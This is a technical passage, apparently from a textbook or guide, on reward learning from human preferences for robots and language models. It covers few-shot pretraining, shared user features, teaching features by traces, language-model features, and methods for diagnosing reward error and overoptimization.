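A network that has learned rewards for opening windows and drawers has probably already learned something about handles. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, exploit this with *meta-learning*, which trains a network so that it can learn new tasks quickly. They used a standard method called MAML:

1. Start from one set of network parameters.
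2. For each old task, take a training step on that task's comparisons and measure how well the adjusted network predicts them.
3. Change the starting parameters so that, after such a step, the predictions are good on all the old tasks.
4. Repeat until the starting parameters work well.

For a new task, the program starts from these parameters and takes up to 40 training steps on the person's answers. Whenever more answers arrive, it returns to the starting parameters and adapts again using all the answers. A version that continued training instead of resetting did better than PEBBLE but worse than the full method.

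Hejna and Sadigh tested it on six Meta-World tasks that the network hadn't seen, using a twentieth of the comparisons that PEBBLE had used. For opening a drawer, they used about 1,250 instead of 25,000. The policies succeeded almost every time on nearly all the tasks, and they matched policies trained on the true reward on every task except pressing a button. On three tasks, using half as many comparisons made little difference.

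The pretraining used ten other tasks in 25 variations each, with 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million comparisons in total. At 4 seconds each, people would need about 1,670 hours to provide them. Pretraining saved 23,750 comparisons on the drawer task, so if people had labelled everything, it would have taken about 63 tasks with the same saving to offset the comparisons used in pretraining.

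A program produced the labels from the known rewards of the ten old tasks. That took no labelling time, but somebody had to write ten reward functions, which reward learning is supposed to avoid. Hejna and Sadigh suggest that if a robot can already do a task, the program can instead label clips of it doing that task as better than clips of it doing something else.

The researchers also ran small tests with real people. One person, who knew the method and the tasks well, taught a simulated arm to close a window, which PEBBLE couldn't learn from the same number of answers. Four people each gave 48 answers to teach a simulated arm to reach an unknown point, and all four got better results with the pretrained network. Performance declined when fewer than 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward. People often couldn't tell the clips apart when the program chose pairs that the networks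 disagreed on, so the researchers let them skip questions and mixed in more random pairs.

The method also improved a real robot arm's performance, but not enough to make it reliable. In the reaching task, the arm stopped an average of about 6 cm from its target with pretraining, compared with 10 to 13 cm without it. Hejna and Sadigh had defined success as stopping within 2.5 cm.

### When pretraining stops helping

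Pretraining helps most when the new task lies between the old ones. In one test, the network had learned rewards for running at ten speeds from 0.25 to 2.75 metres per second, and the new task was to run at 1.5. About 100 comparisons were enough, while PEBBLE did much worse with 1,000. Hejna and Sadigh think training from scratch would work better for a task that is very different from the old ones, but they didn't test how different it would have to be.

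The door-closing task is mild evidence that a reward pretrained on old tasks can carry over preferences the new user doesn't have. A robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it, and PEBBLE made real progress that way from human answers. The pretrained reward encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first, which was unnecessary.

The same concern applies to a general-purpose reward model, such as one pretrained on videos of many robots. Its training set may be enormous and still contain nothing like the preference in question. For example, most videos of robots carrying cups successfully wouldn't reveal that a person wants the cup kept away from a laptop.

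A team can check whether a pretrained reward model helps with a new task by collecting 50 comparisons on that task before adapting the model. Guessing would get 32 or more of them right only about 3% of the time. If the model does no better than guessing, or if after training on the same labels it predicts held-out answers no better than a network trained from scratch, it is contributing nothing to the task. The 50 pairs should include the behaviour that matters to the user, since a model can score well on easy pairs, such as those where one robot succeeds and the other drops the cup.

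### Comparing the savings

All the experiments in this table used simulated teachers. The third column gives the number of labels needed before and after if the researchers measured a saving, or the change in performance if they kept the number of labels fixed.

| Method | Task | Change | What it uses instead of labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REED (Metcalf and colleagues) | walking and running | 500 to 50 comparisons, with a full match on one task of three | all stored steps, extra training |
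| SURF (Park and colleagues) | opening a window | 2,500 to 400 comparisons | ten unlabelled pairs for each labelled pair |
| OPRIDE (Yang and colleagues) | 24 manipulation tasks | score of 33 to 61 with 10 comparisons | 1,000 stored movements per task, some of them skilled |
| UBP2 (Nabail and colleagues) | ten manipulation tasks | 61–63% to 76% success with 500–10,000 comparisons | about 3,000 imagined sequences per action |
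| Few-shot learning (Hejna and Sadigh) | opening a drawer | 25,000 to about 1,250 comparisons | 1.5 million simulated comparisons on ten other tasks |

Metcalf and colleagues point out that REED can be combined with SURF, but both draw on the same stored behaviour, so a tenfold and a sixfold saving are unlikely to multiply into a sixtyfold one. The savings are also measured against different baselines. PEBBLE's 25,000 comparisons for the drawer task were a generous budget rather than a measured minimum, so part of the twentyfold saving may only reflect an excessive original budget.

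The choice of method depends mostly on what a team already has. REED and SURF need only what every training run stores, so they are natural to try first. OPRIDE suits a team whose recordings include some competent attempts. Pretraining on other tasks is worthwhile if many similar tasks will follow and the labels for pretraining either already exist or can come from a simulator.

Even then, a network can require a lot of human labeling time. The drawer took 1,250 comparisons from a simulated teacher. Assuming a person would have to make twice as many, at 4 seconds each, the labeling would take nearly three hours.

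### Features learned from other people

Sometimes the task stays the same and only the user changes. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) studies this case for language models, where people compare two written answers. A single reward for everyone works badly if people disagree. If 51% of people always prefer answer A and the other 49% always prefer B, the best single choice satisfies only the 51%, while a separate reward for each person could satisfy everyone.

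Their method learns features that all the users share:

1. Many people compare answers, and each comparison carries an anonymous code for the person who made it.
2. A network learns to turn any answer y into a short list of features, φ(y), while the program learns a separate list of weights for each person.
3. The program then freezes the network.
4. For a new person, it learns only that person's weights, w.

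The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference in reward between two answers, y and y′, which for the new person is

w · (φ(y) − φ(y′))

Because the network is frozen, the feature differences are known and only w is unknown. This is the same problem as learning the weights for speed and distance in the driving example, except that a network learned the features. The number of answers a new person must give therefore depends on the number of features, not the number of network parameters.

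Estimating the weights of eight features to within 5% of their range, for instance, takes at least 31 answers. Barreto and colleagues say a few examples from the new user are enough, which is plausible for a rough match. The driving and ball-tossing studies suggest that a precise match takes five to eight times the minimum, or roughly 150 to 250 answers.

The methods for choosing questions about hand-specified features can also reduce the labels a reward network needs. Merker and colleagues, for example, write their reward as a weighted sum of features, which can come from a designer, a trained network or a language model. Asking people which feature decided their answer is harder, because learned features usually have no names.

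The shared features still need a large set of comparisons, and it matters who provides them. Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between a model's average loss on the collected comparisons and its average loss across the whole population. With m people who each make n comparisons, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ (g + √(g² + 18gm(A/n + B))) / 3m, where g = ln(2/δ)

Here A measures how much the loss varies between one person's comparisons, and B how much the average loss varies between people. More questions per person reduce only the effect of A. Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1, A and B are both 0.05, δ is 0.05, and the budget is 1,000 comparisons:

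| People | Comparisons per person | Largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.03 |

Asking the same ten people an unlimited number of questions would still leave the bound at 0.35. One question per person is best by this formula. In practice, each person probably has to answer more than one, because one answer gives very little information about that person's own weights. But the calculation is a strong reason to recruit more people before asking the same ones for more labels.

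In experiments with language models, the method's advantage over a single shared reward grew with the number of people and how much they disagreed. If everyone wants the same thing, separate weights don't help, and the theory indicates that the more flexible model may need more examples to reach the same accuracy.

Freezing the features also brings back representation error. The network can still fit a new person whose preferences are unlike anyone else's if some new weighting of the existing features describes those preferences. But if the person cares about something that the network never learned to measure, because it didn't affect the earlier answers, no weighting can express it. The checks for a hand-specified list also apply here.

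## Teaching features separately from the reward

When a robot's list of features lacks one that a person cares about, the person may be able to teach it directly. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for doing this with a robot arm that can detect when its features fail to explain a person's push. The robot pauses, the person teaches it one new feature, and the program uses the original push to set that feature's weight. In their 2022 study of the cup task, Bobu and colleagues extended the method so that people could teach every feature from scratch, and compared it with a reward network.

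### From one movement to 465 pairs

The method learns a feature from *feature traces*, which are movements along which the feature's value only has to decrease. To teach the laptop feature, a person holds the gripper directly above the laptop, where the value is highest, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. Asking people for the feature's value in many states would require many answers, and people are bad at estimating such values precisely.

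The program then does the following:

1. It pairs every state in a trace with every later state, and marks the earlier one as having the higher value.
2. It pairs the first states of different traces with each other, does the same with the last states, and marks each of these pairs as equal.
3. It trains a small network (two layers of 64 units) on all the pairs, so that the network turns the raw state into the feature's value.
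4. Once it has every missing feature, it fits a weighted sum to a few demonstrations or corrections, as it would with a hand-written list.

A trace of 31 states, the average length in the experiments, gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs. Ten such traces give 4,650 ordered pairs, plus 45 pairs of start states and 45 pairs of end states.

Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula and the cross-entropy loss, with feature values in place of summed rewards. For two starting states the target is 50–50, so values of 2.0 and 0.5 would give a loss of 1.90, compared with 1.39 for equal values. Without these equal pairs, the feature could start at 5 and fall to 3 along one trace, but start at 2 and fall to 0 along another. There are only 90 equal pairs, so the program includes each one five times and multiplies its loss by ten. This gives them a total weight of 4,500, about the same as the ordered pairs.

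The 465 pairs give less information than 465 separate answers would, because the 30 comparisons between neighbouring states imply all the rest. If the person drifts back towards the laptop halfway through, many pairs are wrong at once. But traces cover states that demonstrations miss. Someone demonstrating how to avoid a laptop never carries the cup over it, so the demonstration contains no examples of the states where the feature is highest. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest that something like traces could also fill the gaps that random pairs left in their calibrated features.

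### How many traces a feature needs

Someone who knew the method taught the real arm six features, and the researchers tested each on 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from the traces. Four traces were enough to teach the distances to the table and the laptop. A harder feature penalised being above either of two objects and, less strongly, passing between them. Some of its traces had to start below the feature's maximum value, so the teacher also gave the starting value as a percentage of that maximum. Ten traces taught only the general shape of this feature when the network received all 27 position coordinates. When it received just the nine coordinates of the gripper and the two objects, it also learned the finer details.

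Someone also has to choose whether each network receives positions or the gripper's rotation as input. The researchers tried automating this choice by training a network on each kind of input with half the traces, testing both on the other half and keeping the better one. This method chose the right input about 85% of the time, but a wrong choice made the feature worse.

### The robot-arm comparison

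The main comparison had three tasks. In the first, the true reward depended only on distance to the table. The second added a laptop feature, and the third added a personal-space feature that penalised moving close to a person, especially in front of them. In the second and third tasks, all features counted equally.

The baseline was the 27-input reward network for the cup task described earlier. It learned from demonstrations, using the same probability model as the Wulfmeier and Finn studies. The demonstrator varied the start and goal positions, and focused some demonstrations on single features and others on combinations of features.

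| Features in the true reward | Reward network | Separately taught features | States recorded (network / taught) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table | up to 10 demonstrations | up to 10 traces, 1 demonstration | 640 / 374 |
| Table, laptop | up to 20 demonstrations | up to 20 traces, 2 demonstrations | 1,280 / 748 |
| Table, laptop, personal space | up to 30 demonstrations | up to 30 traces, 3 demonstrations | 1,920 / 1,122 |

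A demonstration had 64 states on average, about twice as many as a trace. If a demonstration takes 20 seconds and a trace takes 10, the largest budget requires 10 minutes of guiding the arm for the network and 6 minutes for the taught features.

With one feature, the network eventually learned a good reward, and the routes planned from it were as good as those from the taught feature. With two or three, it learned roughly where the laptop and the person were but balanced the features poorly. Its reward was further from the true one, its routes scored worse, and it gave lower probability to ideal routes. The difference in reward error was significant across the three tasks. The difference in route quality was not significant until the researchers dropped the one-feature task, which they decided to do after seeing the first result.

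In a second experiment, the robot already had two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third. The network received the known features as well as the raw state. Teaching the missing feature still produced a more accurate reward than the network did at every budget up to ten traces or demonstrations, and significantly better routes. The error of the reward learned with the taught feature fell steadily as traces were added, while the network's error showed no such trend and depended heavily on which demonstrations it received.

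### Two differences at once

The two learners differed in both the form of the reward and the kind of human input, so the experiments can't show how much each difference contributed to the results. A person who gives traces also tells the program how many features there are and which movements illustrate each one. The network had to learn this from whole demonstrations. Training a reward network on the traces as well would have helped separate the two effects, but the study didn't include that test.

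The researchers also fitted weighted sums of one to ten random features, each the output of an untrained network. These did worse than the reward network, so a weighted sum alone isn't enough, and the content of the features matters.

The tasks also favoured the taught features, because every true reward was a weighted sum of the features that the person taught. Representation error could therefore come only from a badly learned feature, not from one the person forgot to teach. The experiments used at most 30 demonstrations, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might catch up with more.

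### Traces from novices

Twelve people with technical backgrounds, all new to the method, then taught the table, laptop and personal-space features in a simulator. After practicing on another feature for ten minutes, they gave ten traces for each of the three by dragging the arm with a mouse. The features they taught had errors much closer to those of an expert's features than to those of an untrained network. The difference from the expert wasn't significant, though a study of 12 people could easily miss a real one. Several participants said they knew which traces they wanted to give but found the mouse frustrating.

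The researchers used these features to learn rewards, using an expert's corrections and demonstrations to set the weights. The competing network learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm, which gave it an advantage. When only one feature was missing, the novices' features still produced a significantly more accurate reward. When all three features came from novices, the two methods showed no reliable difference in accuracy.

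A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose all features have equal variance and equal weight, and the error variance of each taught feature is v times the feature's own variance. With one taught feature and one exact feature, the reward's relative error variance is v/2. With three taught features whose errors are independent, it is v, twice as much. A team that relies on novices should therefore write the easy features by hand and have the novices teach only the difficult one.

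The result might improve if people guided a real arm, but the pandemic prevented the study from testing this. Participants were also told which features to teach. Teaching may be harder for people who must first work out what bothers them, especially if it is something like comfort, which has no obvious starting point for a trace.

### Judging which movements are similar

People can teach features without naming them. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, show a person three movements and ask which two are most alike. If the person picks A and B, the program trains a network to turn each movement into six numbers, with A and B close together and C further away:

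loss = max(d(A,B) − d(A,C) + α, 0) + max(d(A,B) − d(B,C) + α, 0)

Here d is the squared distance between two movements' lists of numbers, and α is the margin by which C should be further away. With α = 1, d(A,B) = 2, d(A,C) = 2.5 and d(B,C) = 4, the first term is 0.5 and the second is zero. Training therefore mostly pushes C away from A. Two movements that look different can end up close together if both stay low and avoid the laptop.

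An answer picks one of three pairs, so it carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. In simulation, 100 answers were enough for a small grid task with 19 inputs. On a robot arm, where each movement had 2,037 inputs, 100 answers did not help. Features learned from 1,000 answers predicted new preferences better than features from networks pretrained on 1,000 ordinary comparisons. An untrained network also often beat the networks pretrained on comparisons. The researchers suggest that comparisons had taught those networks confounded features, which were worse than a random start.

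In the user study, ten people each judged 100 triplets and then answered 100 comparisons about an assigned preference, 70 of them for training. The only features that mattered were distance to the table and to the laptop. The shared features learned from all 1,000 judgements predicted the true features about twice as well as an untrained network's. They also predicted preferences significantly better, but the gain was much smaller than in simulation. Some people judged similarity differently depending on the camera angle, and some found it hard to weigh one feature against the other.

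The features worked almost as well for a person whose judgements were not in the training data. This makes the method more attractive for a large group of users than for one. If each judgement took 30 seconds, the 1,000 judgements would take over eight hours. Twenty traces for the same two features would take a few minutes, provided somebody could name the features.

### Asking which features matter

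Sometimes a designer already has a long list of candidate features, but most may be irrelevant. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which of two options they prefer, which option is better on each feature, and, in their own words, which features decided the choice. The program treats any feature the person didn't mention as irrelevant to that choice, and creates extra training pairs by swapping that feature's values between the two options.

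For example, their main task is choosing mushrooms by texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. If somebody mentions only colour and shape, the program can swap or keep each of the other four features, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 extra pairs when the options differ on all four. Suppose the preferred mushroom is 2 units heavier in the original pair. After a swap it is 2 units lighter but still preferred, so training pushes the weight on heaviness towards zero. The extra pairs take no human time, but if the person cared about heaviness and forgot to say so, the program wrongly learns to ignore it.

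With simulated answers, the full method needed fewer pairs than ordinary comparisons, and the advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task with eight features, where GPT-4 turned real people's descriptions into lists of relevant features.

Thirty-six people then took part in a study of the mushroom task, 12 for each type of question. Each person answered 30 questions, five for each of six rewards. The full method again learned fastest. But the researchers told people which reward to apply, so the study tested whether they could answer accurately, not whether they could describe their own tastes.

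People who answered all three kinds of question reported no more frustration than those who only compared mushrooms, and didn't take significantly longer. But the group that answered the feature questions without describing their reasons did take longer, even though it had less to do than the group that answered all three. Differences between the small groups probably explain this, so the results are weak evidence that the extra questions add no time or frustration. A question about six features involves seven choices and a description, so a team should time a few of these questions before counting each as one label.

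### Features from a language model

A language model can propose features without any labels, but labels are still useful for setting the weights, as an experiment by Cao and colleagues shows. They asked a language model to write a complete reward for a simulated walker. It chose the right three quantities (forward speed, uprightness and torso height), but its reward penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, neither of which the task treats as a mistake. Human labels could correct the weights on the three terms but not a speed feature that peaks at the wrong speed, so somebody has to check each feature's formula as well as its name.

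Errors in the code can be subtle. In FLEX, the method from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, the prompt includes example code that averages the penalty over all matching objects. If the weight was right for a laptop alone, adding a phone at the other end of the table halves the penalty for carrying coffee over the laptop.

FLEX needs one typed sentence per correction, plus demonstrations to fit the weights. On simulated arm tasks, it learned the true reward after one or two corrections. In 105 separate tests of each kind of edit, the language model made mistakes in 8.6% of attempts to add a feature, 5.7% of attempts to broaden one and 3.8% of attempts to remove one. If these mistakes are independent, about 17% of corrections that go through all three steps would contain at least one. Asking for the whole new feature list in a single prompt was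 less reliable, scoring 0.64 to 0.99 across seven grid tasks, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the separate steps.

A route can look correct even when the edit was wrong. In one test sequence, a phone lies next to a laptop, and the robot avoids both although its list includes only the laptop, so the user approves. When somebody later removes the laptop, nothing on the list makes the robot avoid the phone. Moving or removing one object at a time would reveal the mistake before the robot carries real coffee.

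Language models can also narrow a network's input without writing any features. Hwang and colleagues use one to read the user's instruction and mask the parts of the state that seem irrelevant. The resulting reward network did at least as well as one that received the instruction as an extra input, whether the preference involved one feature or all five. The network still has to learn how to compute a distance from coordinates, but there are fewer coordinates it could mix up.

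| Source of the features | Labels that teach the features | Labels that set the reward | Work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature traces | up to 10 traces per feature | 1–3 demonstrations, or a push | Bobu and colleagues |
| Similarity judgements | 1,000 from ten people | 70 comparisons per person | Bobu and colleagues |
| Existing list, with questions about each feature | none | 30 questions per person, for six rewards | Peng and colleagues |
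| Language model that compares routes | none | a small number of demonstrations | Peng and colleagues |
| Language model that reads corrections | one or two sentences | demonstrations | *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* |

### A worked choice

Suppose the cup robot has features for height and cup angle, and its owner keeps pushing it away from their body. The designer suspects that a personal-space feature is missing. The designer can write the feature, have the owner teach it, or train a network.

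To write it, the designer needs a formula. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) recommends putting any curves into the features and keeping the reward itself a weighted sum, with weights fitted to people's preferences. The formula for personal space in the robot-arm study does this:

max(0.3 − √((y/3)² + x²), 0)

Here x and y are the gripper's sideways and forward distances from the person, in metres. The feature reaches 30 cm to each side and 90 cm in front. A language model could draft the code, but the designer would still have to plot and check the result.

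To teach the feature, the owner moves the gripper away from their body in about ten directions, going further in front than to the sides. This takes five minutes, allowing 20 seconds to reposition the arm before each trace, plus ten minutes of practice.

| | Write it | Teach it | Leave it to a network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designer's time | 30 minutes (assumed) | none | none |
| Practice | none | 10 minutes | none |
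| Human input | the original push | 10 traces and the original push | 500–5,000 comparisons |
| Total for one owner | about 30 minutes | about 15 minutes | 1–11 hours |

The network's range uses the earlier estimate for a whole manipulation task, at 4 seconds per comparison, and doubles it for real people. Ten demonstrations would take only about seven minutes, but in the robot-arm study they gave a less accurate reward than ten traces did. A compromise is to train a small network for only the missing part, as in the earlier driving study. Its 70 training comparisons per person would take about 50 minutes at 44 seconds each.

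For one owner, teaching is the quickest option. If several owners want different amounts of space, the designer can make the 30 cm and 90 cm values adjustable. If each owner needs two minutes to set them, writing the feature takes less total time once there are three or more owners. Teaching is better if people's preferences don't fit the formula, for instance if somebody wants more space on the side of an injured arm.

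Before using a taught feature, the designer should train it on eight of the ten traces and check that its value falls along the other two. If it doesn't, more traces from new directions may help, or the network may need fewer inputs. The owner can also reject the feature after looking at a plot of it.

The network makes sense if nobody can write the feature or demonstrate it with a movement that takes it from high to low. Looking careful might be such a feature, since it could depend on speed, smoothness and timing together. The network is also the fallback when the robot has only camera images and cannot reliably locate the person in them, because the feature traces in these experiments relied on known object positions.

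## Finding out which errors more data will remove

After a first batch of labels, a team has to decide whether to collect more to correct the learned reward's mistakes. More labels will help if the mistakes are estimation error. They will waste people's time if the feature list lacks something important, or if the new labels come from the same situations as the old ones. Two plots can usually separate these cases. One shows the error on held-out answers as the number of labels grows, and the other shows the same error on behaviour produced by optimising the learned reward.

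### Drawing the first plot

The first plot needs no new labels:

1. Set some movements aside and test only on comparisons between them. If a movement appears in both training and testing, a network can do well by memorising its score. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested on all 1,770 pairs of 60 movements that the network had never seen.
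2. Train both learners on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the remaining labels, several times each with different random subsets.
3. Plot the average test error against the number of labels.

Cross-entropy loss is a better measure here than accuracy because it changes more smoothly. It doesn't fall to zero even for a perfect reward. If people reverse one answer in ten, for instance, the lowest possible loss is 0.33 per answer. This minimum is the same for both learners, so it doesn't affect where their curves cross.

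If the error has the form a + b/n, where a is a floor that labels can't remove, two points on the curve are enough to estimate the floor:

a = 2 × (error with 2n labels) − (error with n labels)

Suppose a feature-based learner's error is 0.104 with 1,000 labels and 0.102 with 2,000. Its estimated floor is 2 × 0.102 − 0.104 = 0.10, so more labels can remove only about 0.002 of the remaining error. If a network's error falls from 0.4 to 0.2 over the same range, its estimated floor is zero and it is still improving quickly.

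A third point shows whether the formula fits, because each time the labels double, the error should drop by half as much as it did the time before. If each drop is only about 30% smaller than the last, the error is probably falling as 1/√n, and the formula will give a floor that doesn't exist.

Error can also stay nearly flat at first and then fall as labels are added. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained language models of many sizes to predict which of two answers a much larger reward model would prefer. All of them did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and all improved with more. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons helped a lot. A team that stopped at 1,000 labels could have wrongly concluded that the networks couldn't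 learn the task.

A small test set can also hide improvement from more data. With 200 test answers and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so an improvement of two points could easily go unnoticed. Testing both learners on the same answers makes the estimate of the difference between them more precise than either score alone.

### Where the curves cross

The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Let the error of a four-feature learner be 0.10 + 4/n and that of a network 400/n, in the same arbitrary units. The 4 reflects the four weights to estimate, since squared error grows in proportion to the number of features in the bound of Zhu and colleagues. The network behaves as if it had 400 weights. The curves cross at

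n = (400 − 4) / (0.10 − 0) = 3,960

or, in general, at the difference between the two b's divided by the difference between the two floors. The table shows how far the crossing moves if one of the assumptions changes.

| Feature-based error | Network error | Labels at the crossing | Time at 4 seconds each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 + 4/n | 400/n | 3,960 | 4.4 hours |
| 0.02 + 4/n | 400/n | 19,800 | 22 hours |
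| 4/n | 400/n | never | – |
| 0.10 + 4/n | 40/n (pretrained) | 360 | 24 minutes |
| 0.10 + 4/n | 0.05 + 400/n | 7,920 | 8.8 hours |
| 0.10 + 4/n | 0.10 + 400/n | never | – |
| 0.10 + 4/n | 40/√n | about 160,000 | 178 hours |

The number of labels a network needs to match a hand-specified feature list depends as much on the list's error floor, the error that more labels can't remove, as on how quickly the network learns. If the floor is cut to a fifth, the network needs five times as many labels to catch up, and if the list is perfect, the network never catches up. The grid maps of Wulfmeier and colleagues come close to this last case. They computed the true reward directly from the features they supplied, so, as they note, a network that learned its own features could at best match the supplied ones.

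The last row has the same network error at 100 labels as the first row, but the error falls more slowly, so the crossing comes at 40 times as many labels. A prediction from a short pilot is therefore rough. It can distinguish hundreds of labels from tens of thousands, but not 3,000 from 6,000.

When design time is counted, the network is more accurate at first. If writing the four features takes two hours, the network can learn from 1,800 comparisons at 4 seconds each, and reach an error of 0.22, before the feature-based learner gets its first comparison. The feature-based learner overtakes it about two minutes later, after 34 comparisons, and has the lower error until about 4.4 hours of total human time. So in the first row of the table, the features are worth writing only if the total human time available is between roughly two and four and a half hours. Reusing them for a second user widens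 that range.

### Testing the reward on the behaviour it produces

Because of distribution shift, the first plot can look excellent even when the reward is useless. The second plot requires some new labels. For each training size, the team freezes the learned reward, trains a new policy on it from scratch, and asks people to compare clips of that policy with each other and with clips of good behaviour, such as demonstrations. The team then plots the reward's error on these comparisons next to the first curve.

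The policy should be new because the one that trained alongside the reward can perform well even when the reward is faulty. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) showed this with a simulated running cheetah. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original policy trained while the reward was being learned, from one million steps to eight million. Longer training improved the original policy but made new policies trained on the finished reward worse. After long training, most of the compared clips showed good running, and few showed the transition from bad to good. The researchers suspect that the reward then guided untrained policies poorly. If so, the early clips of bad running are worth keeping in the training set instead of replacing them with newer ones.

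The same clips also help locate the fault. A team can check how the learned reward scores its own policy and how it scores the good behaviour:

- If it scores its own bad policy higher, the reward is wrong.
- If it scores the good behaviour higher, the reward may be fine and the policy training has failed to find that behaviour.

Tien and colleagues found errors in both the reward and the policy training on the running cheetah task. A reward learned from 780 comparisons gave its own policy a score of 1,608 and a much better runner 1,101. With 52,326 comparisons, the scores were 191 and 816, so the extra labels had corrected the ranking. The researchers attributed this correction to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. The policy was still poor, so the next thing to fix was the policy training.

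Even a reasonable reward fails if the optimisation goes far enough. Gao and colleagues generated n answers with a language model and picked the one with the highest learned reward. As n grew, the true reward first rose and then fell, following

true reward = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary answers, and the true reward peaks at d = α/2β. With more comparisons, the true reward was higher and fell less. Picking the best of n stored movements in this way is also a cheap first version of the second plot, as it needs no policy training.

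The peak rises very slowly with more labels. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, tuning n each time, and found that the best true reward grew in proportion to √(ln M), plus a constant. A simple argument gives the same form. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and if rewards are normally distributed, the best of 2M answers is on average at most √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the mean. This limit is 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as many labels raise it by only 37%.

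The trend held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted the results nearly as well, so the exact formula is uncertain. With either one, a policy's performance can look almost flat while the reward is still improving. Both language-model studies used labels from another model, and neither tested robots.

### Confounded features

The rows of the crossover table in which the network has no floor assume that it will learn the true reward if given enough labels. Tien and colleagues show how this assumption can fail. They took a policy trained on the true reward, made it choose random actions between 0% and 100% of the time, and labelled every pair of the resulting movements without error. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must touch a target. In the other two tasks below, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on their arm. Each pair of figures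 gives results for the policy trained on the learned reward, then for the policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Comparisons | Test accuracy | Learned reward | True reward | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | 780 | 94% | −1 / −6 | −13 / −6 | 4% / 83% |
| Reacher | 7,140 | 96% | −12 / −15 | −12 / −6 | 5% / 83% |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 97% | 45 / 3 | −43 / −6 | 10% / 83% |
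| Feeding | 780 | 89% | 91 / 13 | −153 / 129 | 6% / 99% |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96% | 106 / 69 | −45 / 129 | 44% / 99% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 98% | 277 / 124 | −27 / 129 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 780 | 87% | 19 / 10 | −57 / 248 | 0% / 97% |
| Scratching | 7,140 | 92% | 18 / 13 | −68 / 248 | 0.3% / 97% |
| Scratching | 52,326 | 93% | 17 / 10 | −47 / 248 | 1% / 97% |

In every row, the learned reward gives the worse policy the higher score. Test accuracy rises with more comparisons in all three tasks, but only the feeding task improves much. In Reacher, the true reward is lowest with the most labels.

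The arm in Reacher learned to fold up and spin. In the training data, joint speed correlated slightly with reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. Optimisation then pushed the speed far beyond the range in the data, where even a small weight produces a huge score. When the researchers removed the inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, performance improved drastically. Performance fell almost in proportion to the number of these inputs they added back.

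The feeding error involved an input that did matter. The spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the network learned to reward a smaller signed distance to the mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance. If x is the distance in front of the mouth, the learned score −x equals the correct score −|x| whenever x is positive. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, the correct score is −10 but the learned score is +10, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. A designer who wrote the feature as an absolute distance would have prevented this error without any labels.

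Only comparisons that show the spoon behind the mouth can distinguish the two formulas. If one random pair in 1,000 includes such a movement, there is a 46% chance that 780 comparisons contain none, and a single such pair would have little influence on the fit. Ten pairs deliberately constructed to include the movement would be far more useful than thousands of random ones.

The large dataset was also less varied than its size suggests. Its 52,326 comparisons were all the possible pairs of 324 movements, while the 780 were all the pairs of 40, so it had 67 times as many labels but only eight times as many movements. Since the labels contained no mistakes, the only information they gave was a ranking of the 324 movements. That ranking takes about 2,240 bits, so in principle about 2,240 well-chosen answers could have provided the same information. The study is strong evidence that relabelling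 similar behaviour doesn't remove confounding, but weaker evidence about the effect of 52,326 comparisons of fresh movements.

Scratching is one of the clearest cases in which a hand-specified feature helped where more labels didn't. Training on tens of thousands of labels, enlarging the network and removing irrelevant inputs all failed. The true reward depended on the combination of touching the right place, moving between touches and not pressing too hard. Performance improved drastically when the researchers added one input indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully.

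### Noisy answers and hidden information

Tien and colleagues repeated the experiments with imperfect simulated teachers like those in B-Pref. One teacher answered randomly with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and another skipped pairs of bad movements. Rewards learned from these two teachers were at least as accurate on test data as those learned from the perfect teacher, but they produced far worse policies. Some rewards with 99.5% accuracy on held-out answers produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. In one test with the teacher that answered randomly, adding comparisons made the policy worse, even though the share of wrong labels stayed just under 3%.

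The result for skipping seems to contradict B-Pref, where skipping did no harm, possibly because B-Pref collected answers throughout training, whereas these comparisons were all collected beforehand. If people skip the worst pairs and nobody asks again, the network gets little information about bad behaviour, which was also the problem with the running cheetah. People should probably still be free to skip a pair they can't judge, but not to skip one just because both movements are bad.

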